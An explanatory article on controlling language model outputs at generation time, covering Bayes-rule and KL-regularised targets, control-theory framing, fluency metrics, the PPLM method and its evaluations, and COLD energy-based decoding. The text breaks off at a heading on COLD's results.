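# Steering language model outputs by optimisation: attribute gradients, energy functions, guided diffusion and activation control

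## How language models generate text and what steering tries to change

Steering a language model means changing the text it produces by intervening in its computation as it runs, while leaving its weights (the billions of numbers set in training) unchanged. It can be used, for example, to give restaurant reviews a positive tone or to keep insults out of chat replies. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used small classifiers to push the internal state of OpenAI's GPT-2 toward a chosen topic or sentiment. Later methods score whole sentences, guide models that refine a text out of noise, predict how half-written text will turn out, or add a fixed vector to the model's internal state. These methods work very differently, but most are designed to draw text from the model's own distribution, reweighted to favour text with some chosen property.

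### How a model produces the next token

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new unit. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, put the starting alphabet at roughly a hundred symbols and the finished vocabulary at around ten thousand, so that several paragraphs of English come to about a hundred to a few hundred tokens. The model learns a vector for each token in training, and generation starts by looking these vectors up.

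The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and averages their values, with more weight where the match is close. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vectors they received instead of replacing them:

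$$z = h + f(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h' = z + g(\mathrm{Norm}(z))$$

Here $h$ holds the vectors entering the layer, $f$ is attention, $g$ is the feedforward network and Norm rescales its input. The running sum from the first layer to the last is the residual stream, and a token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, or activation. This additive structure makes steering by addition possible. A vector added to the stream at layer 10 passes to layer 11, although later layers may amplify or cancel it.

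After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into logits, one score $\ell_j$ for each token $j$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(x_t = j \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(\ell_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\ell_k)}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the lowest logit by 1 changes them to about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The probabilities don't change if all three logits rise by 1, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

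The program running the model draws one token at random from these probabilities, often from a shortlist (Dathathri and colleagues kept the ten likeliest), appends it to the text and runs the stack again. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so implementations store them in a key-value cache and compute only the newest token's. Everything the earlier text contributes to later predictions passes through this cache, which is why Dathathri and colleagues chose it as the place to push. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole text:

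$$p(x) = \prod_t p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

### The distribution that steering aims for

Let $a$ be an attribute, such as "this review is positive". The unsteered, or base, model gives the probability $p(x)$ of a text $x$. An attribute model, usually a classifier, estimates $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that $x$ has the attribute. The aim of steering is to sample from $p(x \mid a)$, which means producing texts with the attribute in the same relative proportions as the base model would. Bayes' rule gives $p(x \mid a)$ from $p(x)$ and $p(a \mid x)$.

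$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

The factor $p(a \mid x)$ favours texts with the property, and $p(x)$ keeps them readable. When Dathathri and colleagues dropped $p(x)$ and followed the classifier alone, the text soon became what they call "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", strings that score well but that nobody would write.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the prompt is "The meal was" and the base model can finish it in only three ways.

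| Continuation | Base probability | Attribute probability | Product | Energy | Target | Target with attribute factor squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not worth the price | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| decent | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| not to be missed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each by that sum gives the target distribution. The probability of "not worth the price" drops from 0.6 to 0.2 but not to zero, because the classifier gives it a 0.1 chance of being positive. "Decent" becomes the most likely ending even though it isn't the most positive one, because the base model gives it three times the probability of "not to be missed".

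Squaring the attribute factor before multiplying raises the probability of "not to be missed" to about 0.50 and nearly eliminates "not worth the price". The exponent controls the strength of steering. An exponent of 0 leaves the base model's distribution unchanged, and larger exponents increasingly concentrate it on whatever the classifier scores highest. Only an exponent of 1 gives $p(x \mid a)$; an exponent of 2 counts the same evidence twice. Practical strength settings, such as a step size or the length of an added vector, have broadly similar effects but don't match any exact exponent.

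Strength has a price, which KL divergence measures. For a steered distribution $q$ and base distribution $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

and it is zero only when the two are identical. In the example, the average attribute probability is 0.30 under the base model, 0.54 under the target and 0.69 under the squared version. The divergence from the base model is 0.37 for the target and 0.90 for the squared version. So the first 0.37 of divergence buys 0.24 of attribute, and the next 0.53 or so buys only about 0.15.

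Many papers write the same thing in terms of energy, the negative logarithm of the product:

$$E(x) = -\log p(x) - \log p(a \mid x), \qquad p(x \mid a) \propto \exp(-E(x))$$

Better texts have lower energy, as the table shows. The notation is convenient because adding energies multiplies distributions, as Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. A second attribute is another term in the sum, and a weight on a term acts as an exponent on the corresponding probability. When the variables are continuous, the slope of the energy also gives a direction to move in, which Langevin sampling follows with added random noise.

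Dai and Du attach two conditions. The sum gives the right distribution for several attributes only if those attributes are independent once the text is known. Each component must also be accurate where the combined distribution has its probability mass, which may be a region with few training examples. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may be inaccurate on cheerful writing about tax law.

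### Rewards in place of attributes

Often the desired property comes as a score and not a probability. It might be the output of a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, or the result of running a program's tests. Write the score as $r(x)$. The usual objective is to find the distribution $q$ that maximises expected reward minus a charge for leaving the base model:

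$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The solution is the base distribution with each text reweighted by its exponentiated reward:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\exp(r(x)/\lambda)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\exp(r(x)/\lambda)$$

To prove this, we can rewrite the objective in terms of $q^*$ as $\lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ maximises the objective. Attribute control is the special case $r(x) = \log p(a \mid x)$, where $\lambda = 1$ gives Bayes' rule and $\lambda = 1/2$ gives the squared version from the table.

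Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL term, the best $q$ puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. The model in the example would answer "not to be missed" every time. This would happen even with a flawless reward, so it is a separate problem from having a reward that measures the wrong thing. The paper cites studies of translation, summarisation and dialogue in which maximising reward made the output less fluent and more repetitive. The penalty also helps with flawed rewards, because a larger $\lambda$ keeps $q^*$ closer to the base model and leaves less room to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

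Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing the target distribution from choosing how to sample from it, two decisions that are easy to confuse. The reward may not match what people want, or the sampling method may never get close to $q^*$. You can't tell from a bad output alone which of these happened.

### Why nobody can just list the texts

In the toy case, we can sample from the target using a three-row table. With a vocabulary of ten thousand and texts of a hundred tokens, the table would need $10^{400}$ rows, one for each possible text, and $Z$ would be a sum over all of them.

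Some algorithms avoid $Z$ by comparing two complete texts at a time, so that it cancels. Generating from left to right is also difficult because the reward is defined on the finished text, but the model has to choose each token before the text is finished. Suppose each word in the earlier example is a token. Two of the continuations begin with "not", so the base model gives "not" a probability of 0.7, while the target gives it $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$. After "not", "worth the price" is six times as likely as "to be missed" under the base model, but "to be missed" is 1.5 times as likely as "worth the price" under the target. A classifier that sees only "The meal was not" would probably score it as negative, even though half of the target's probability is on continuations that begin with "not".

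Getting the 0.5 right requires knowing how every completion of "not" would score. In general, the exact next-token rule is

$$q^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x)/\lambda) \,\big|\, x_{\le t}\big]$$

where the expectation runs over everything the base model might write next. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the target "non-causal" for this reason. Practical methods estimate that expectation, or revise whole drafts, or nudge the internal state and settle for an approximation.

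Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that nudging the final hidden state by adding one vector per position can produce only a restricted family of distributions. The target $q^*$ generally lies outside that family, so even the best choice of vectors may not reach it.

### The language of control

A good part of the recent literature borrows its vocabulary from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats. The state is whatever a system carries from one step to the next. The input is what the controller adds. The cost is what the controller tries to keep low. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, describe text generation in this form:

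$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t, \omega_t)$$

The state $s_t$ consists of the key-value cache and the output of the last layer, the input $u_t$ is a vector added to that state, and the random element $\omega_t$ is the sampled token. The objective is to maximise expected reward minus $\lambda \sum_t \|u_t\|^2$. This resembles the KL-regularised objective, but it penalises the size of the input rather than its effect on the text. These can differ greatly, since an input that raises every logit equally leaves the token probabilities unchanged, while another of the same size may reorder the most likely tokens. Entesari and colleagues therefore weight inputs by how much they alter the token probabilities. Over a whole text, the KL divergence is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over texts that the steered model writes, so an early change also affects which later contexts enter the average.

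A heater on a timer is an open-loop controller because it delivers the same heat whatever the temperature, while a thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the room's temperature and responds. Adding the same vector to the hidden state at every token is open-loop steering. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a closed-loop method, in which the correction at each layer depends on the gap between a desired reading and the observed activation. Every language model feeds its sampled tokens back to itself, but it does this even without steering, so this feedback doesn't make adding a fixed vector closed-loop.

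There are also two directions in which to apply all this. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, treat a generative model as several dynamical systems nested inside one another, and two of them matter most for steering. From token to token, the state is the text so far, together with its cache, and every step involves chance. From layer to layer, the state is the activation $h_\ell$, the number of layers fixes the number of steps, and with the weights frozen nothing is random:

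$$h_{\ell+1} = B_{\ell+1}\big(h_\ell + u_\ell(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $B_{\ell+1}$ is the next layer and $u_\ell$ is the controller's addition. Each step from one token to the next includes a full pass through the layers. A method can be closed-loop in one direction, across tokens or through layers, and open-loop in the other. For example, it can choose a new addition for each token but apply it at one layer without checking how later layers change it.

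A prompt sets the starting state, and fine-tuning changes $f$. Prompting needs no access to the model's internals, but its effect depends on how well the model responds to instructions. Fine-tuning requires training in advance, which must be repeated when the goal changes. Steering adds computation during generation, but its goal or strength can differ from one request to the next. Korbak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning with a KL penalty and steering during generation are two ways of approximating the same $q^*$. All these approaches can be combined.

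### Measuring fluency and repetition

Computing the KL divergence requires the token probabilities of both models, and most people want to know something simpler, namely whether the text is still any good. The standard automatic check is perplexity. A scoring model reads a text of $T$ tokens, and

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as it would be if 20 tokens were equally likely. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. Perplexity depends on the scoring model, so results from studies that used different scoring models are not comparable.

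Perplexity is only a rough proxy for fluency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) includes a small set of continuations scored by OLMo2-13B. A string of repetitions and a passage in very simple language had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an odd place had the highest. Steering that makes a model repeat itself can therefore look like an improvement. The choice of metric can also change how systems rank. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) reports very different rankings under perplexity and under SLOR, a related score that corrects for how common the individual words are.

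Distinct-n detects repetitive loops by dividing the number of different n-word sequences in a text by the total number of n-word sequences. "Good food good food good food" has six words, two of them different, for a distinct-1 of 0.33, and five word pairs, two of them different, for a distinct-2 of 0.4. Dathathri and colleagues filtered out repetitive samples by averaging distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 and discarding samples below a threshold. Kong and colleagues multiply distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4 to get one diversity score. Words picked at random from a dictionary would score very well on any of these measures, so papers also report perplexity.

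## Plug and Play Language Models: pushing hidden states with classifier gradients

In 2019, the strongest methods for controlling the topic or tone of a language model's text involved training the whole model. CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, learned about 50 control codes, such as "Politics" or "Reviews", which a user puts at the start of the prompt. Adding a code required more training. Other researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on human ratings of how positive its text was. Dathathri and colleagues' Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) left GPT-2 unchanged and attached an attribute model that had either about a thousand parameters per attribute or no parameters at all. Faster and stronger methods have since replaced PPLM, but several reuse parts of it.

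### A method borrowed from image generation

The name and the basic recipe come from Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. They wanted pictures of a chosen class $y$, and combined a model of what images look like, $p(x)$, with a separately trained classifier, $p(y \mid x)$. Their sampler starts from some image and repeatedly changes it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) + \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

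The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image toward ordinary-looking pictures, the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it toward the class, and the $\epsilon_3$ term adds random noise so that repeated runs give different pictures. With $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_3$ set to zero, the sampler only raises the classifier's score and can produce an unrecognisable image that the classifier labels with high confidence. The method is called "plug and play" because anyone can replace the classifier without retraining the image model.

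Nguyen and colleagues got poor results when they adjusted individual pixels, and better results when they adjusted a compressed code that a generator network turns into an image. Text requires a similarly indirect approach because there is no small step from the token "good" to the token "great". PPLM therefore adjusts the model's hidden states, which are continuous.

### One token, step by step

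Suppose the prompt is "The potato" and the target topic is science. With $H_t$ standing for the key-value cache across all layers, PPLM produces the next token as follows:

1. It runs a forward pass. The model reads the newest token along with $H_t$ and computes the base probabilities $p_{t+1}$ for the next one.
2. The attribute model computes a score, $\log p(a \mid x)$, from the model's output.
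3. A backward pass computes how a small change to each number in the cache would change that score. Training uses the same procedure, but to change weights.
4. PPLM adds a small step in the direction of the gradient to a correction $\Delta H_t$, which starts at zero. It repeats the scoring, the backward pass and the step three to ten times.
5. A final forward pass with the cache $H_t + \Delta H_t$ gives new probabilities $\tilde p_{t+1}$.
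6. PPLM blends $\tilde p_{t+1}$ with the base probabilities and draws a token.

Let $\tilde H_t = H_t + \Delta H_t$ be the corrected cache and $g$ the gradient of the attribute score with respect to it. The update in step 4 is

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \frac{\alpha\, g}{\|g\|^{\gamma}}, \qquad g = \nabla_{\tilde H_t} \log p(a \mid \tilde H_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to normalise. Each layer has its own normalising term. The step has length $\alpha \|g\|^{1-\gamma}$. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues used $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.03$, so every step has length 0.03 in each layer whether the classifier's slope is steep or almost flat. Ten such steps can move a layer's cache by at most 0.3.

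For topics, they took three steps with $\alpha = 0.01$ and normalised instead by the largest gradient seen so far in the passage. This makes the steps smaller where a topical word would be unlikely. They updated only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, which gave more fluent passages. For sentiment, they updated the whole history.

### Two attribute models

The simpler attribute model is a bag of words, a list such as "atom", "chemistry", "laboratory" and "telescope" for science. Its score is the log of the total probability that the next token is on the list:

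$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{i} p_{t+1}[w_i]$$

The word-list score needs no training. Suppose only three tokens can come next: "recipe" with probability 0.7, "chemistry" with 0.2 and "laboratory" with 0.1. The listed words, "chemistry" and "laboratory", have a total probability of 0.3, so the score is $\log 0.3 = -1.20$. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $-0.70$ for "recipe", $+0.47$ for "chemistry" and $+0.23$ for "laboratory". Following the gradient therefore lowers the unlisted word's logit and raises the listed words' logits in proportion to their current probabilities.

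PPLM carries these changes back through the layers to the cache instead of applying them directly to the logits. Changing the cache also affects related words that aren't on the list. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws".

It's hard to write a word list for sentiment, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a discriminator, a single-layer classifier that predicts a label from the average of the model's last-layer hidden states over the text. They trained it on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, then used it on prompts such as "The potato" and "The country".

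The discriminator can't score the next token's effect until the model has processed that token, which hasn't been sampled yet. PPLM feeds in an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, because gradients can't pass back through a random draw. If "awful" has probability 0.7 and "lovely" has 0.3, the input is 0.7 of one vector plus 0.3 of the other. The discriminator scores the text so far plus this averaged token, and the gradient runs back through the average to the cache. The gradient estimate is biased, because the network's response to an average of two words is not the average of its responses to each. General methods for getting gradients through random choices exist, but Dathathri and colleagues expected them to converge more slowly.

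### Why the gradient alone ruins the text

A classifier trained on real sentences gives arbitrary scores to strings that nobody writes, because it has learned nothing about them. Some directions in the cache therefore raise the score without making the text more positive, and repeated steps find those directions, as they do in image space. With a bag of words, the usual failure is a loop in which the text keeps repeating the same words. The gradient raises listed words in proportion to their current probability, and language models tend to repeat recent words, so a listed word that has just appeared probably gets most of the next increase.

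PPLM has two ways of holding the text near the base model. One is a KL term in the objective, with a weight of 0.01, which penalises the distance between $\tilde p_{t+1}$ and $p_{t+1}$. At the first step the two distributions are identical and the term has no slope, so it only begins to pull back once the text has started to drift. The other is a geometric average of the two distributions at the moment of sampling:

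$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{\beta}\, \tilde p_{t+1}^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\; p_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

Here $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\gamma_{gm}$ was between 0.8 and 0.95. If the updates move two tokens from base probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 to 0.5 each, averaging with $\gamma_{gm} = 0.9$ returns them only to about 0.67 and 0.33, which is a mild correction given how unlikely the second token was under the base model.

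These safeguards can fail at larger step sizes. Dathathri and colleagues varied the step size while steering the prompt "The potato" toward science. At 0.01, the text cited researchers at Johns Hopkins University. At 0.05, it began repeating the word "experiment" after one sentence, and at 0.1 the repetition began within the first sentence. The threshold isn't sharp, since at 0.03 one sample read normally and another looped. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens prevented the loop in that case.

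Unlikely combinations of prompt and topic needed two or three times the usual step size. "Plug and Play Language Models" describes the results as fluent and sensible, but one passage about a pizza restaurant includes the phrase "space for an outdoor space space". Adding several attribute models together is just as easy to set up, and the results are just as uneven. One sample steered toward winter, politics, kitchens and positive sentiment opens with Vladimir Putin signing a law on oil companies and continues with the delights of frozen food.

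### What the original experiments measured

The experiments used the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues combined seven word lists with 20 neutral openings, such as "In summary", and kept three samples for each pair, giving 420 samples per method. For sentiment, they used 15 openings and kept 45 samples each for positive and negative.

"Plug and Play Language Models" compared four variants to separate the effect of the gradient updates from that of reranking. Reranking generates ten samples, discards repetitive ones and keeps those that the attribute model scores highest. Nine outside annotators compared the variants in pairs without knowing which was which. Three annotators judged each pair, with "both" and "neither" as possible answers, and the majority answer counted. They also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

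| Variant | Topic match | Fluency (topics) | Sentiment match | Fluency (sentiment) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The paper's text swaps the 11.1% and 15.8% figures. Its table lists 11.1% for the base model, which is consistent with the 35.8-point gain the paper reports for gradient updates.

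On topics, the gradient added 36 points, while reranking added about 5. Part of this gap exists because the word list ranks finished samples badly. If each draw had an independent 11.1% chance of being on topic, a perfect judge keeping the best three of ten would get about 36% on topic, more than twice what reranking achieved. The size of the gradient's own effect is also a little uncertain. With updates alone, the breakdown by topic lists only 4.7% for space and 5.8% for computers, which would bring the seven-topic average down to 34%, so either those entries or the overall figure of 46.9% must be wrong. With reranking added, the breakdown agrees with the overall figure and ranges from 27% for military topics to 69% for politics.

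On sentiment, reranking alone did slightly better than the gradient alone, and it did so without the loss of fluency. The averages hide a large difference between attributes. The paper's appendix separates positive from negative and adds clickbait, for which the authors trained another discriminator:

| Attribute | Base model | Reranking only | Gradient updates only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
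| Positive | 3.7% | 28.1% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| Negative | 34.8% | 54.8% | 37.8% | 72.6% |
| Clickbait | 36.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% | 60.7% |

The gradient helped greatly with positive text, which the base model rarely wrote. For negative text and clickbait, updates alone changed the match by 3 points in either direction, which could easily be chance with 45 samples. Yet adding updates to reranking raised both by more than 10 points. One explanation is that the updates produce both more strong examples and more degraded text, and reranking then removes the degraded text. The fluency ratings fit this explanation, falling to 2.79 with updates alone and recovering to 3.29 with both. Perplexity did not reflect this drop in fluency, since it was 41.8 with updates alone and 42.1 for the base model.

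### Comparisons with CTRL, weighted decoding and fine-tuning

With both updates and reranking, PPLM roughly matched CTRL. It scored 56.0% against CTRL's 50.0% on the five topics for which CTRL had a code, and 70.0% against 76.7% on sentiment. PPLM had the advantage of choosing from ten samples, while CTRL generated one per prompt.

Weighted decoding, the other main baseline, changes the output probabilities directly. For topics, it multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11 before sampling, and scored 35.7% against PPLM's 47.8%. For sentiment, it applied Bayes' rule one token at a time, multiplying each candidate token's probability by the classifier's probability that the text would then be positive or negative. This scored 18.9%, about the same as no steering. A likely reason is that the classifier averages over the whole text, so a single token hardly changes its output. PPLM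 normalises its steps, so they have the same length however small the classifier's gradient is. That helps to explain why PPLM worked where weighted decoding didn't, but it also means PPLM steers more strongly than Bayes' rule would.

The match percentages depend on what each sample was compared with. PPLM's sentiment score was 73.7% in the comparison of variants, 61.1% against weighted decoding and 84.4% against the fine-tuned GPT-2. The GPT-2 comparison covered only positive text.

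An outside classifier trained on film reviews labelled 77.8% of the fine-tuned model's samples positive, but annotators rated only 13.3% positive (26.7% according to the appendix). Some gap is normal because annotators could answer "neither", which wasn't an option for the two-label classifier. Unsteered text also scored higher with the classifier (52.2%) than with annotators (19.3%). But the fine-tuned model's gap of 50 to 65 points is too large to explain this way, and it's a good reason to distrust sentiment results that rely on a classifier alone.

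### Detoxification, and how PPLM fared in later tests

To reduce toxic language, Dathathri and colleagues trained a discriminator on labelled internet comments and moved the model's hidden states against its gradient. Some of their prompts were adversarial triggers, nonsense strings that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Volunteers judged 50 samples for each of ten triggers, and the share rated toxic fell from 63.6% to 4.6% without any reranking.

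The effect was much weaker for ordinary prompts naming an ethnic or religious group, where toxic outputs fell from 15 of 150 to 10 of 150. None of the three groups showed a statistically significant drop, and in one the count rose from 4 to 5. Adversarial triggers depend on a network's exact internal values, so perhaps almost any change to the cache would stop them working. Applying random changes of the same size would test this explanation.

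*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested PPLM on a larger GPT-2 with 1,000 non-toxic prompts, after retraining the toxicity classifier for that model. The toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged across prompts, barely fell, from 0.527 without steering to 0.520 with PPLM. On prompts that led equally often to positive and negative text, steering toward positive with PPLM raised the positive share from 50.0% to only 52.7%, compared with 94% for the paper's own method. PPLM also raised perplexity from 29 to 142, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a few extremely bad outputs.

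PPLM performed better in *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), where people rated the positivity of book chapter continuations on a scale of 1 to 5. Unsteered text from GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, scored 3.18. PPLM moved this to 3.53 when steering toward positive and 2.62 toward negative, and the text stayed almost as book-like. Decoding may account for some of the difference between the two studies. Krause and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalised repetition, while Liu and colleagues sampled from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Sampling makes strange output more likely when steering has damaged the distribution.

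By 2023, PPLM was mostly used as a baseline for newer methods. *Air-Decoding* (2023) reports an average toxicity of 0.30 for PPLM and 0.185 for its own method, and suggests that a single classifier has trouble changing the text very much.

### Cost, horizon and sampling

PPLM's most obvious drawback is speed. Ten updates require ten forward and backward passes for each token, while ordinary generation needs one forward pass. On GPT2-XL, Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token without steering and 3.116 with PPLM, which is about 50 times slower. *DisCup* (2022) reports that PPLM took 37.39 seconds to generate 20 tokens, or nearly 2 seconds each.

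Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, measured 148.5 seconds per token for PPLM in a chat model, far above the other timings and too slow for conversation. They instead used PPLM once, offline, to generate responses with each attribute, then trained adapters on those responses. Adapters are small modules inserted after each layer, and those for each attribute added less than 1.5% to the model's parameters. With adapters, generation took 0.123 seconds per token and needed no gradients. An outside classifier found the right attribute in 70.0% of adapter responses and 49.5% of PPLM's, and human judges also preferred the adapters on this measure. However, the adapter responses had a narrower vocabulary, with many instances of "horrible" and "wonderful".

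Besides being slow, PPLM looks only one token ahead. The word list scores the next token, and the discriminator scores the text so far plus one blended token. When steering towards positive sentiment, PPLM would probably avoid "not" after "The meal was", and so miss the phrase "not to be missed". Value functions look further ahead by estimating how the finished text will score.

PPLM also does not sample exactly from $p(x \mid a)$. Nguyen and colleagues had already left out of their sampler a test that rejects some moves to correct for errors. PPLM drops the noise term as well, so its cache updates are plain gradient ascent and all the randomness comes from drawing tokens. Normalised steps, geometric averaging, restricting sampling to the ten most likely tokens and reranking each change the distribution further. Nobody can write down the resulting distribution, and a strength setting that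 works for one topic may ruin the output for another.

### What later methods kept

Like PPLM, Krause and colleagues' method, GeDi, keeps the base model frozen and multiplies its probabilities by an attribute probability, but it computes no gradients during generation. It uses a smaller language model trained to generate text in both the desired and the undesired class. GeDi compares the probabilities this model assigns to each candidate token under the two classes, which gives attribute scores for all candidates at once. Generation with GPT2-XL took 0.095 seconds per token, more than 30 times faster than PPLM.

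Liu and colleagues also modify the output, adding $\alpha(z^+ - z^-)$ to the base model's logits, where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of small models trained on desirable and undesirable text respectively. Since this needs only token probabilities, they could apply it to GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which exposed the 100 most likely tokens but no hidden states. PPLM can't be used through that interface because it needs access to the hidden states.

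Later methods also steer models by changing their hidden states. Some add a fixed vector to the activations. The vector's direction is computed once, in advance, so these methods don't need a backward pass at every token.

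## Energy functions over whole sentences

PPLM adjusts the next token but never revises earlier ones, which makes some tasks awkward. Suppose we have the first and last sentences of a story and want a model to write the sentence between them. The missing sentence has to lead toward the ending, but a left-to-right model reaches the ending only after it has written that sentence. In 2022, three research groups published methods that start from a complete draft, give the whole draft an energy (lower for better text) and revise it repeatedly to lower the energy.

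### Several requirements, one energy

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, express each requirement as a function $f_i(y)$ that is higher when the text $y$ meets it better. The energy is a weighted sum:

$$E(y) = -\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(y)$$

For the missing sentence, one energy term uses GPT-2 to measure how well the draft follows the opening. Another uses a model that reads from right to left to measure how well the draft fits the ending. A third is the log-probability that GPT-2 gives the ending after reading the draft, and a fourth rewards the draft for using keywords that appear in the ending but not in the opening. To control sentiment as well, we could add a classifier's $\log p(a \mid y)$.

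The terms compete, so someone has to choose their weights. Qin and colleagues tuned the weights on held-out examples. When they removed the right-to-left, prediction or keyword term, human raters scored the stories' grammar higher (4.35 to 4.61 on a 5-point scale, up from 4.17) but their overall coherence slightly lower.

Sampling from $p(y) \propto \exp(-E(y))$ doesn't require the normalising constant $Z$, which is the same for every text. Samplers that accept or reject proposed edits use the ratio of two texts' probabilities, $p(y')/p(y) = \exp(E(y) - E(y'))$, in which $Z$ cancels. Gradient-based samplers use the slope of $\log p(y)$, which doesn't depend on $Z$.

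The standard gradient-based method is Langevin dynamics. It repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \nabla E(x) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient moves $x$ downhill, and the noise keeps it from settling at the lowest point. If the steps are small and the noise matches the step size as above, then in the long run $x$ visits each region about as often as $\exp(-E)$ says it should.

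### COLD decoding, step by step

Langevin dynamics changes its variables by small amounts, which is impossible with discrete words. COLD therefore replaces each word of the draft with a soft token, a vector $\tilde y_t$ holding one logit for every word in the vocabulary. The language model's input for each soft token is an average of the word vectors, weighted by the softmax of those logits. PPLM used such an average only for the next token.

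The starting logits come from the base model's own most likely continuation. COLD then updates all positions together:

$$\tilde y^{(n+1)} = \tilde y^{(n)} - \eta \nabla_{\tilde y} E(\tilde y^{(n)}) + \epsilon^{(n)}$$

The fluency term compares the soft token at each position with the language model's prediction for that position:

$$f_{\mathrm{LM}}(\tilde y) = \sum_t \sum_v p_{\mathrm{LM}}(v \mid \tilde y_{<t}) \log \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde y_t)(v)$$

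It is highest when the two sets of probabilities match.

In a simple example, the prompt is "The meal was" and the vocabulary has only two words, "good" and "bad". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and a sentiment classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being positive. We assume that the classifier's output for a mixture of the words is the same mixture of 0.9 and 0.1. Both energy terms have a weight of 1, and the soft token starts with logits of 0 and 0, so its weights are 0.5 and 0.5.

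The slope of the fluency term is the model's probabilities minus the current weights, which is $-0.2$ for "good" and $+0.2$ for "bad". The slope of the classifier's log-probability is $+0.4$ and $-0.4$. These add up to $+0.2$ and $-0.2$, and multiplying by a step size of 0.5 gives changes of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. If the noise is $+0.06$ and $-0.04$, the new logits are 0.16 and $-0.14$, and the weights become 0.57 and 0.43. COLD took 2,000 such steps, with a step size of 0.1.

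COLD then has to turn the soft tokens back into words. Taking the highest logit at each position often gives clumsy text, because the competing energy terms have pulled neighbouring positions in different directions. Instead, COLD works from left to right, using the language model to find the $k$ most likely next words given those already chosen, and picks the one with the highest soft logit. When the task requires certain keywords, COLD adds them to the candidates. If the draft stops mid-sentence, the base model finishes it by ordinary decoding.

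### What COLD achieved

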